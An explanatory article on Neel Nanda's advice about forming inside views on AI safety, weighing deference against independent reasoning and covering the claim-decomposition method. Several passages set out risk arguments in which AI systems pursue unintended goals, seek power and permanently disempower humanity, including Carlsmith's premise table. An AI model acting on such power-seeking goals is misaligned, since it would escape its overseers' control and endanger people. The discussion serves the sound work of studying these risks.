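# Neel Nanda's "Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety"

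## What the post is and what it means by an inside view

*Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* is a short practical guide by the AI researcher Neel Nanda, published on 17 August 2022. People in AI safety try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Newcomers often hear that they should work out for themselves whether the danger is real and what would reduce it. People in the field call the result an "inside view", meaning a model and an argument of one's own. Nanda first tells newcomers that inside views matter less than many of their colleagues think, then gives them a method for building one and four timed exercises to practise it.

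The post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and on LessWrong, a larger affiliated forum. Nanda also linked to it from the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He gave himself one hour to write it, which he admits did not help keep it short. The post is for readers who already know something about AI safety and the debate over inside views. He later clarified in a comment that he meant it for aspiring researchers and also for people going into policy, operations or community building, where he had often seen the same push to form inside views.

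Its longer predecessor, *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, was posted on the EA Forum on 7 March 2022 and is also on Nanda's blog. People who link to one post often mean both. The March post is a personal account with advice. The August post condenses its general argument into a few bullet points and adds a step-by-step method and exercises. It does not repeat the definition of an inside view, which is in the March post.

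Nanda wrote the March post while working at the AI company Anthropic on interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained neural network computes. By the time Filan (2023) interviewed him for the AI safety podcast AXRP, he had left to do independent research. He now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he came to the job "by accident", when the previous lead stepped down a few months after he joined. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, explains that the team has since given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more directly useful problems.

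### A model of one's own

Nanda concedes in the March post that the concept is fuzzy. Roughly, a person has an inside view when they have a clear model and argument that leads from basic, reasonable beliefs about the world to a conclusion such as "working on AI safety is important", without having to rely on deferring to other people. A person who defers believes the conclusion mainly because smart people they respect believe it, which Nanda also calls having an outside view. His examples of inside views are long written arguments, including Joseph Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI and Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most tasks.) Both address whether AI is a danger at all. A person can also have an inside view on a narrower question, such as whether interpretability is the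 best way to reduce the danger, and may well have thought through one of these questions while deferring to others on the other.

Forecasters use the same two terms for something else. In work that began in the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky contrasted two ways of making a prediction, such as how long a project will take. A planner who takes the inside view reasons from the particulars of the case, while one who takes the outside view starts from how long similar projects took. Nanda, who names this usage after Philip Tetlock, the political scientist who studied what makes forecasters accurate, sets it aside in March. Forecasters generally hold that the outside view predicts better. Nanda had picked up the opposite impression, that inside views are good and outside views bad, from the rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong who try to reason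 better. But in that community, "inside view" meant thinking for oneself and "outside view" meant trusting others.

The two distinctions are independent. Someone who estimates when AGI will arrive from how long earlier technologies took to mature has an outside view in the forecasting sense but an inside view in Nanda's, since the argument is their own. Someone who adopts a respected researcher's hunch about the date has an inside view in the forecasting sense but an outside view in Nanda's. So evidence that base rates beat intuition does not show that deferring to others beats thinking for oneself, but a reader who confuses the two distinctions will think it does. Those who read only the August post are more likely to make this mistake, because Nanda uses "outside view" there to mean trusting senior researchers and omits the warning.

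Inside views are also closely related to what LessWrong users call gears-level models. The Alignment Forum's *gears level* entry defines these as models whose parts constrain one another so tightly that it is hard to imagine one part being different while the rest stay the same. The term comes from a LessWrong author who writes as Valentine, and the usual example, repeated in LessWrong's *gears level* entry, is a box of gears. Anyone who can see the gears turning alternately clockwise and counterclockwise can work out the direction of a hidden one, and would struggle to picture a single gear reversing while still locked to its neighbours. Valentine suggested testing how far a model has this property by asking whether it makes predictions, how much else would follow if it turned out to be false, how incoherent it is to suppose that the model is accurate but one variable is different, and whether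 someone who forgot the value of one variable could work it out from the others. Valentine added that passing these tests is not the same as having gears.

When applied to AI risk, the tests distinguish between two people who agree on the conclusion. Nanda reports that he began with roughly the view that AGI seems scary because intelligence is important and smart people think the matter is serious. He could later explain that training adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, and that this might produce a network that itself pursues a goal. That goal might differ from the one its developers trained it toward, and a system with such a goal might have reason to seek power. If somebody showed that trained networks never come to pursue goals of their own, a person with the later view would know which step of the argument had failed and which later steps depended on it. A person with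 the earlier view couldn't work out what the finding changed and would have to ask the smart people again.

Nanda acknowledges that the later version still includes a good deal of deference. He was taking nearly every step on trust: that AGI will come at all, that it will come through deep learning, that networks with internal goals of this kind are a real possibility, and that they would have an incentive to seek power. But he could now identify where he was trusting somebody, and he writes that "expanding the tree of concepts like this is what progress looks like".

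Nanda tries to separate his inside view, which is what he believes from his own intuitions and models, from what he believes all things considered, after also weighing other people's opinions. He bases big decisions on the second, which he expects to be more accurate. He keeps the inside view separate mainly to avoid an information cascade. In his example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob would have doubted Alice alone, but he sees two believers and joins in with more energy than either. Charlie then sees three believers, though all their confidence may rest on Alice's opinion, counted several times. If everyone had said how much of their confidence was their own, Charlie could have combined their opinions correctly.

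That distinction is older than either post. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry, it began with a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who lamented that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney took up the point in a 2008 post. Little happened until about 2017, when Katja Grace applied the idea in several posts and Gregory Lewis drew an equivalent distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". An independent impression, which by definition excludes deference, is close to an inside view but need not come with an argument. A strong gut feeling that AI is dangerous would count as an independent impression, but Nanda would not call it a model.

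### Why everyone defers somewhere

If an inside view could not rely on other people at all, nobody would have one about anything large. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a set of workshop slides that shares much of its material with the August post, starts from this problem and describes two caricatured extremes, both of which the presenter calls "obviously ridiculous". In the first, a person has a deep argument from first principles for why AI safety matters and fully understands every step and all its implications. This is out of reach because the world is too complicated, and because people who have thought about these questions for much longer still disagree. In the second, a person believes AI safety matters only because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on the danger, says so, which leaves them with nothing to reason with.

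Nanda's example is AI timelines, the question of when AI will match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. To answer it without deferring to anyone, a person would have to judge how fast chips will improve, how long investors will keep paying for larger training runs, whether governments will restrict the technology or race each other to build it, and whether deep learning will keep yielding gains as it scales. Nanda lists economics, AI hardware, international relations, tech financing, deep learning and politics as relevant fields, and guesses that no one in the world is remotely close to being an expert in all of them. In a long reply to the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed and gave himself as an example. He thinks he has an inside view on "biological anchors", a method that forecasts AGI by using the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take. But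 he hasn't looked into the data behind Moore's Law, the long-run trend in chip density that such forecasts rely on, and takes other people's word for it.

Nanda's own timelines in March also rested partly on deference. He had moved from the thought that AGI must be possible, since nature managed intelligence once, to a biological-anchors estimate of around thirty years. That estimate assumed that computing power is the bottleneck, which he believed because of some heuristic arguments about trends and because lots of smart people believe it. Nanda treats inside views as a matter of degree because he and Shah differ from a complete novice in how many levels of argument they work through before they start trusting someone. He also expects forming an inside view to be slow. A PhD takes years to give someone an inside view of one small research area, he notes, and he thinks the question of whether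 AGI is an existential risk is much harder than most thesis topics.

Shah added that he did not think anyone was advocating the zero-deference ideal. He is probably right about what people meant by the advice, but Nanda understood it differently.

### Where the advice came from

Nanda began to take AI safety seriously in the final year of his mathematics degree at Cambridge, which he finished in 2020. He accepted the simple arguments, such as that something smarter than humans is scary, but barely knew what people in the field did all day. He recalls in *About Me* that he had interned at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading, and finance was a safe alternative that he knew he would enjoy.

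People in the field told Nanda that he needed to "form an inside view about AI Safety". By his account in the March post, he took this as a duty to establish conclusively whether AI safety was a real problem, and then which research directions were useful, so that he could work on the best one. He thought he had to do this alone, because working on something just because smart people endorsed it seemed bad and low-status. He also thought he had to finish before taking a permanent research position, which meant before he graduated. He could see that many smart people held contradictory views on these questions, so most of them had to be wrong somewhere, and he was trying to do better than them within months. He describes himself as an anxious person who handles uncertainty badly, and the task made exploring the field so unpleasant that he almost gave up on entering it.

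He got unstuck by acting before he had an answer. After graduating, he spent a year on three consecutive internships: mathematical and theoretical safety work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, experimental work on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He realised he was risking little, since he could return to finance in a year or two. He took an introductory course and asked every researcher he met how their work was supposed to reduce the danger. One researcher at OpenAI said he had also started without clear inside views, and had formed them over time by thinking and being in a research environment. Nanda found this very helpful.

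At the end of the year Nanda had several offers and joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, without being sure that this was the best option. Months later he still saw "big holes" in his understanding, where he was confused or deferring, but he did not think they were holding him back much in the short term. His experience is a good counterexample to the belief that one must settle everything before starting. However, he had a Cambridge mathematics degree, a lucrative fallback and daily access to Olah, whose judgement was unusually good to rely on. The same holes would do more harm to a newcomer working alone, without anyone of that calibre to rely on.

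The workshop slides repeat this story in four lines under the heading "How this hurt me": the stress, the search for the "one true agenda" before graduating, nearly giving up, and the discovery that good research was possible anyway. The slides list no author, date or venue, but the biography is plainly Nanda's. Some passages, including the list of practice questions and the sample argument for working on AI risk, match the August post nearly word for word. The post took an hour to write, so it may well have started as a talk, but nothing in the slides shows which came first.

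The sixteen slides include two exercises, while the post has four. Participants first spent five minutes breaking a question of their choice into smaller claims. Later they had fifteen minutes to improve the result by breaking it down further, looking for counter-arguments, or reading something and summarising it. The presenter also worked through examples that Nanda left out of the post. In one, the claim that AGI will probably arrive within fifty years depends on three others: an arbitrarily good language model would have human-level intelligence, current techniques will keep improving with more computing power and data, and there will be enough computing power by 2070. Another lists objections to the claim that AGI would by default want to cause a catastrophe: companies have no economic incentive to build a dangerous system, smaller accidents will give warning, alignment may prove easy,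 and AGI may not be the kind of thing that wants anything. The presenter closed with a list of resources and, as an experiment, a sign-up form for participant-run discussion groups.

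## Whether newcomers should think for themselves or defer

### Four reasons, unevenly weighted

In March, Nanda gave four reasons for forming an inside view. It might lead to truer beliefs. It might be good for the community, because someone who works a question out alone will sometimes notice a hole that better researchers missed. It helps motivate people, since it is hard to work on something they don't believe in. And it improves research, because a sense of why the work matters guides the small decisions a researcher makes each day.

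He gives these reasons different weights. He is "pretty unconvinced" by the argument from truth, because it isn't hard to find smarter people who have thought about a problem for longer and adopt their beliefs. On biosecurity, he happily defers to Gregory Lewis. He thinks community health is a legitimate reason but would put at most 5% of his effort into it. Motivation matters a great deal to him, which he attributes to his tendency to overthink. His summary ranks motivation above "research quality = impact", with community health far below. The ranking doesn't name truth. "Impact" may stand for it, since he introduces true beliefs as something people need in order to have an impact, but it would be odd for him to rank a reason he finds unconvincing as equal to research quality.

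In his August post, Nanda starts with truth, which he calls the obvious reason to form inside views. He spends most of his argument arguing that inside views are overrated as a way to find the truth, and he covers motivation and research quality in one sentence.

### Is copying experts more accurate?

Nanda argues that an inside view feels to the person holding it like simply how the world is, but that this feeling can't be a reliable sign of truth, because many people hold inside views that contradict one another and all find their own compelling. As crude alternatives, he suggests that a newcomer could list five smart, high-status alignment researchers and either take a majority vote on every question or pick one researcher at random and believe everything that person believes. He thinks neither method is great, but predicts that they would get closer to the truth than the vast majority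 of inside views.

The point about contradiction applies to the five researchers too. If they hold five incompatible views about which research agenda is best, a newcomer who copies one at random has at most a one in five chance of being right. Copying is still better if the newcomer's own chance of being right is lower, which is plausible after a few weeks of reading. But Nanda relies on the researchers being more competent, and he offers no data on that.

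A majority vote can also be right more often than any of the voters. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 68% of the time (34.6% for exactly three right, 25.9% for exactly four and 7.8% for all five). If they all copy one judge, the majority is right only 60% of the time. The same is true if just three of them share a single opinion, because those three decide every vote. And if some bias in their field leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge and is right about 32% of the time.

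Taking the majority view on each question can also produce inconsistent beliefs. Suppose one researcher thinks that AGI is near and that alignment is hard, two think only that AGI is near, and two think only that alignment is hard. Each claim wins three votes to two, but four of the five researchers reject the combination. A newcomer who adopted the majority view each time would believe both claims but deny their conjunction, a problem that copying one person avoids.

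Nanda's March post directs readers to Lewis for a defence of deferring, and Lewis's position is much stronger than Nanda's. Lewis holds that people should almost always give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. In his example, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, while Beatrice, who has the same evidence and is just as good a judge, is 40% confident. An outsider who knew nothing about trees would average the two and settle on 60%, and over thousands of such disagreements would do better than by siding with either of them. Lewis thinks Adam should do the same. If Adam then moves the answer back towards his own estimate, he counts that estimate twice. Where experts know far more, Lewis compares relying on one's own judgement to consulting a sundial when there is an atomic clock in the room.

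Lewis recognises that a community in which everybody deferred would stagnate, because nobody would find new evidence. Its members would also miscount the evidence they had. If Beatrice averages her own 40% with someone else's 80% and reports only the resulting 60%, a third person who began at 40% will average 80, 60 and 40 and arrive at 60%. Averaging the three original views, 80, 40 and 40, gives the correct figure of about 53%. This is a small information cascade. Lewis's remedy, which Nanda adopts, is to report one's own view separately.

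Separate reporting prevents double counting, but it can't correct an error that everyone on the list shares. Richard Ngo raised this problem two years before Nanda's posts, in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020). Shlegeris had written that people in effective altruism generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Ngo replied that this fails wherever the movement is systematically wrong. He argued that on those questions long-standing members will have worse opinions, and nobody inside will notice because they all agree. His example was the possibility that AI risk is "actually not a big deal." He later added that Shlegeris had treated the movement's experts as simply the people with good opinions, and so overlooked the difference between deferring to one's community and deferring to the wider world.

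This objection applies to Nanda's five alignment researchers when the question is whether AI is dangerous at all. People who doubt the danger seldom go into alignment, so almost all alignment researchers would say AI is dangerous whether or not it is. A commenter called Emrik made the same point about philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of philosophers surveyed overall. The selection effect is weaker on narrower questions, such as which research agenda is most promising. In March, Nanda did say that the vast majority of people thought AI safety was nonsense, and told readers to take that seriously before devoting their lives to it, but the five-researcher test leaves those people out.

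Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives some reasons to expect shared errors. Many of the field's organisations and training programmes depend on a small group of donors connected to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have friends and partners in the same offices. Five of these researchers are therefore unlikely to be as independent as the judges in the calculation, though this doesn't show that their beliefs are false.

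### Whom people trusted, and how the forecasts turned out

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's timelines as independent when all of them came from the same ten or so people. He asked readers whom they relied on most, second most and third most. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who developed the biological-anchors forecast. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

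Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together in their write-up of the survey results because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. So a newcomer who polled the five most trusted outsiders would have got three of the five opinions from one school of thought. But Clarke also found more variety than he had expected, and more people relying on themselves. The survey is weak evidence for either impression. The respondents were volunteers, and they ranked names without saying how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide for themselves how thoroughly they must check a borrowed view before it counts as their own, and one commenter suspected that some claimed an inside view because it is cool to have one.

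Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI by different groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

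This counts against the idea that averaging many experts is safe, since these experts erred in the same direction. Some people with detailed models of their own did better. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Todd counts among the most accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. Someone who had deferred to Kokotajlo would have been closer than someone who deferred to the median researcher. But a newcomer in 2022 could not easily have known that, and when progress beats expectations, the forecasters who predicted the fastest progress score well whether or not their reasons were good. Benchmark scores and company revenues also don't test anyone's view of whether AI will cause a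 catastrophe.

Todd's own errors show another advantage of having a model. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Because he had a model, he could work out why he was wrong, whereas someone who had copied his 32% would have learned only that it was wrong. He had put progress halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024. He also had not fully appreciated that on the curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

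Nanda has, if anything, become more wary of confident views. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that people in AI safety tend to be overconfident about how the future will go, and that he refuses to say in public when he expects AGI or how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. He explained that listeners anchor on what prominent people say without asking whether being good at interpretability means he knows anything about timelines. He also thinks the exact numbers make little difference to what anyone should do. In his view, AGI could plausibly arrive very soon, in 10 to 20 years, or much later, and alignment could be easy or intractable, so the community should spread its efforts across these possibilities, with a large share on AGI arriving soon.

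Nanda's silence prevents one kind of information cascade, but it also keeps others from combining his opinion with their own. Clarke would rather people gave their numbers and said where they came from, as in "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines". That seems better for listeners who will pay attention to the source as well as the number, and Nanda evidently doubts that many will.

### Believing something and choosing what to work on

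In his reply to Nanda, Rohin Shah questions whether accuracy is the right test. He thinks the reason to form an inside view is that it enables better research, and he was surprised that the August post mostly left this out, since Nanda had made the point himself in March. Shah quoted the March passage and added a longer text of his own. In it, he says the debate over deferring to experts is mostly about who reaches correct conclusions, and he takes no side. He argues that research is supposed to extend what people know, which requires a detailed model whether or not that model is more accurate than the experts.

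In Shah's example, Bob asks Alice, an alignment expert he trusts, what would be most valuable to work on. She says "probably robustness of neural networks", which roughly means making them behave well on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Her short answer leaves out the reasoning behind it, which includes a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and some sketches of solutions. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that she didn't mean and that does nothing for alignment. Shah thinks Bob should first work out how solving robustness would reduce the danger, using senior researchers to decide "what to think about, rather than what to believe".

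Suppose Bob does this and concludes that it is more valuable to work on impact regularisation, which means penalising an AI system for affecting the world more than its task requires. If he had to bet on who was right, he should bet on Alice. But he has to choose a project, and Shah estimates that he has perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness, where he lacks Alice's models, and perhaps a 50% chance on impact regularisation. Robustness is the better choice only if progress on it is worth more than 50 times as much. Shah thinks it probably isn't, so Bob should follow his own view while believing that Alice's is more likely to be correct.

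Shah chose these percentages for illustration, and his conclusion depends mostly on the size of the gap between them. If the chances were 10% and 30%, robustness would have to be only three times as valuable, and Bob's trust in Alice might reasonably be enough to decide the matter. A mentor could also narrow the gap. Shah notes that if Alice could supervise him, Bob could carry out her agenda, which would probably have more direct impact than either solo project. Shah doesn't estimate how much her guidance would improve Bob's chances, but if it raised his chance on robustness from 1% to 25%, robustness would need to be only twice as valuable.

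Nanda had used a similar example in March, in which the newcomer has no view at all. Ten good researchers all believe different things, and only one of them may be right. All things considered, a newcomer should give each a 10% chance. But Nanda thinks the newcomer will get much more done by picking one at random, fully adopting that person's views and concentrating on their agenda. This is true only if progress on an agenda grows faster than the time spent on it. Someone who splits their time equally among all ten is certain to spend a tenth of it on the right one. If that produced a tenth of the progress, the expected result would be the same as from picking one. But if it produces only a hundredth, because research takes long immersion, picking one is ten times better in expectation.

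Both examples separate what a person should believe from what they should work on. Shah wants Bob to build the model that guides his work, whereas Nanda lets the newcomer borrow one. Nanda says a mentor's main role is to lend out a conceptual framework, and that absorbing Chris Olah's was one of his top priorities at Anthropic. Borrowing is realistic for someone in Nanda's position, but a newcomer who knows Olah only from his papers is closer to Bob with his 1%.

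Nanda conceded most of this in his reply to Shah. He agreed that anyone who wants to lead alignment research needs an inside view, however accurate that view is, and that he had not stressed this enough. He later added a note to the LessWrong version directing readers to Shah's comment. He still thought it fine for researchers to form their views on the job or after starting a PhD, while working under a mentor. Part of the disagreement arose because Shah had assumed that the advice was only for researchers.

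Shah set a lower bar for people in policy, operations and community building, which was to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. One check he had considered was whether they could describe an experiment, in enough detail for a programmer to run it today, that would show an AI agent pursuing a subgoal useful for almost any goal. He suspected that this level of understanding is what people often mean by an "inside view". If so, much of the advice Nanda was resisting requires less than he thought, although many people in operations would still fail Shah's check.

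Two other LessWrong commenters said the answer depends on the kind of thinking a person has to do. One argued that the point of an inside view is to generalise, which copied opinions fail to do. On this view, deferring works well for thoughts somebody has already had, and newcomers should start where people they respect suggest, then learn for themselves what is going on around one piece of the problem. The other argued that a journalist or policy adviser gains a lot from knowing what the top five researchers believe and why, but that a researcher whose job is to produce new ideas shouldn't start there, because new ideas come from knowing an unusual combination of facts, and someone who absorbs what everyone else knows will tend to reach the same conclusions. This commenter quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who advised getting a problem reasonably clear and then refusing to look at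 any answers until one has thought it through. The second commenter's view conflicts with Nanda's claim that understanding several researchers' models leads to much better research, and neither side offers evidence beyond experience and anecdote.

### Working without a model

Nanda explicitly tells readers they don't have to form an inside view, and says he knows people who do great safety work without one. In March he was thinking of research assistants, engineers and operations staff, who can find someone smart they trust and do what that person thinks best. Shah accepted that people do great work this way on projects where a mentor has the inside view, but he couldn't immediately think of anyone doing great independent research without one. Nanda agreed that he would advise independent researchers differently.

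*Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (Wentworth, 2023) suggests why the mentor matters, though it wasn't written in response to Nanda. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that most people in most fields have no real model of why things work, and that those who feel like impostors are often right. His grandfather did well for years as an estate agent without knowing that clients came to him because he was active in town politics and events. When he withdrew from these in old age, business dried up and he couldn't tell why. People can succeed by accident like this where results quickly show them what works and easy gains are plentiful. If either condition is missing, accidental success is much less likely. Wentworth thinks even a wrong model helps, because it lets a person test things systematically and learn something general from a failure.

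A commenter objected that in machine learning the less principled method sometimes wins. TRPO, an algorithm for training AI systems by trial and error, has a careful mathematical justification for limiting the size of each update, while its successor PPO is cruder and works better. Wentworth replied that he was not talking about mathematical elegance. Inventing either algorithm required working out that overly large updates were spoiling the training, and a person who only fiddled with settings would probably never have discovered that. However, both algorithms come from a field where an experiment soon shows whether an idea works, so they are poor evidence about research meant to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

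Some parts of AI safety get quick feedback. An interpretability researcher can often check whether a method has correctly identified what part of a network does, but cannot quickly test whether the method makes extinction less likely. A mentor can supply some of the missing correction. For a researcher without a mentor, Wentworth's argument is a good reason not to use Nanda's permission.

The researcher's own view may still be inaccurate. Nanda suggests judging experts by whether they would find out if they were wrong, so he is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers. Alignment researchers have much the same difficulty as moral philosophers in finding out whether they are wrong about AI's threat to human survival, but so does a newcomer who disagrees with them.

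Nanda and Shah also disagree about how people form a view on that question. Nanda expects inside views to form naturally while people do useful work, and warns against locking oneself in a room for months to meditate on safety. Shah replied that he had formed his views more or less in the way Nanda warns against, although he was also reading other people's work and talking to fellow graduate students. He agreed that working on a topic such as learning from human feedback will give someone a view of that topic, but said that a view of the overall risk takes reflection, "because you can't just run experiments on AGI".

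## The method: break claims down, and understand before judging

### Zooming in

For people who do want to think the question through, Nanda offers a procedure he calls zooming in. They take a large, confusing claim and break it into smaller claims that would together support it, then break those down in turn. His example is the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from AGI, which he splits into four:

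1. AGI will arrive in the next 50 years (more than 50% likely).
2. If people create AGI, by default it will probably want to cause an existential catastrophe.
3. If AGI exists and wants to cause one, it will probably succeed.
4. People can do things today that make such a catastrophe less likely.

All four claims are still black boxes, which a person accepts without understanding why they hold. Nanda still counts the split as progress because there is now an obvious next thing to think about. Each claim only has to be plausible if the earlier ones are true, not certain.

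Nanda gives a number only for the first claim. As an invented example of how the claims combine, suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in time, a 50% chance that it wants to cause a catastrophe if it arrives, and a 60% chance that it succeeds if it wants to. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%. The fourth claim is about how far people can reduce that 24%, so it isn't part of the product. Someone who thought the risk was 24% and that nobody could change it would have no reason to work on it.

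The workshop slides break down the first box, AGI within 50 years, into the three supporting claims about language models, improving techniques and computing power by 2070. They base the second claim on scaling laws, the regular way in which networks have improved as developers add computing power and data. Someone who doubts that even a perfect language model would have human-level intelligence should lower the 80%, but not to zero, because the three claims describe only one route to AGI and it might come from another kind of system.

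Nanda's fifty-year horizon was reasonable to argue about in 2022, but it is undemanding on 2026 evidence. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, more than twenty years before Nanda's limit. The panel took AGI to mean AI that beats the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that makes human AI researchers redundant to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their forecast after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On the claim that current techniques will keep improving, Todd predicted in 2025 that four drivers of progress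 would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. The four are initial training, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to compute an answer, and the software that lets them act as agents.

Someone drawing the tree today would spend little time on whether AGI will arrive by 2072 and much more on the year it will arrive. The year also matters for the fourth claim, since research that needs a decade to produce results is of little use if AGI arrives in 2027.

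Exercise 1 is to pick a high-level question that feels important, set a timer for five minutes and expand it as far as possible. Nanda intends the five minutes as a minimum, to build momentum. Most of his sample questions include both answers, as in "The world could/couldn't coordinate to not build AGI", so a reader can also break down the side they doubt.

### Marking the gaps

Shlegeris gave similar advice in 2020, borrowing an idea from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician can type "sorry" in place of a step, and Lean treats that step as proved and checks the others. A complicated proof might start as a single sorry, which the mathematician replaces with three smaller ones, and so on until none are left. Shlegeris wants people to know where the sorrys are in their own arguments. He is happy for a step to read "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so", because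 writing it down gives them a better idea of what kind of news should change their mind.

Shlegeris's first argument for AI safety was that a superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it, so finding out might be valuable. He later noticed several objections he had not addressed. AI might gain power gradually, some other drastic technology might come first, or useful safety work might have to wait until people know what AGI will look like. He thinks there are pretty good answers to all three, but his mistake was not realising that he needed them.

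Lean confirms that the conclusion follows if the missing steps are true. Nobody can run that check on a tree of four English sentences about AGI risk, so someone can mark every black box and still overlook a gap between them.

The best-known tree of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023 a group of superforecasters gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

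| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
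| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%. These totals don't show where the forecasts differed. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which include the timing of advanced AI and the difficulty of alignment, but much less worried that a misaligned system would get far.

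Even in this tree, Carlsmith doesn't argue for the 65% he assigns to his first premise. It comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on his colleagues' investigations and on expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own number.

His premises can also be grouped, roughly, into Nanda's. The second, third and fourth cover what Nanda compresses into AGI wanting to cause a catastrophe, and their probabilities multiply to about 21%, well below the invented 50%. A newcomer whose estimate dropped like that after breaking down the claim might have discovered something their first guess ignored, or the extra steps themselves might have lowered the number.

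### How a tree can mislead

The second possibility is the subject of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which warns against estimating a probability by listing stages and multiplying their probabilities. In his example, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about even odds at each of six stages, and so a roughly 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump won.

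The multiplication is correct, but people are bad at supplying the numbers. Carlsmith lists the main problems. People struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so it is hard for them to judge how much that should raise the probability of the later ones. They also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so every extra premise lowers the total. Four premises at 80% each give only 41%. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false, which makes his 5% a lower bound. In the invented example above, a 10% chance of catastrophe by some other route in the remaining 76% of cases would raise the total risk from 24% to about 32%.

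The superforecasters' answers may show the effect. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six together, though some of that gap could come from multiplying medians. To check himself, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in six by then. He also points out that a short argument can have the opposite fault of hiding how many things have to be true.

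In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, writing as So8res, lists what must go right for humanity to survive, rather than what must go wrong for catastrophe to occur. There must be some way to use early AGI to make the world safer, and a leading organisation must have time to do it. Researchers must solve technical alignment and foresee every lethal problem early enough. The organisation must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones and must not leak the technology. Any one failure could be enough for catastrophe, so Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He had already told Carlsmith, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), that 5% was much too low.

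If survival requires four things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 59%. If catastrophe requires four things to happen, each with an 80% chance, it is 41%. The difference of 18 percentage points comes from the choice of calculation, since neither one includes any evidence about AI.

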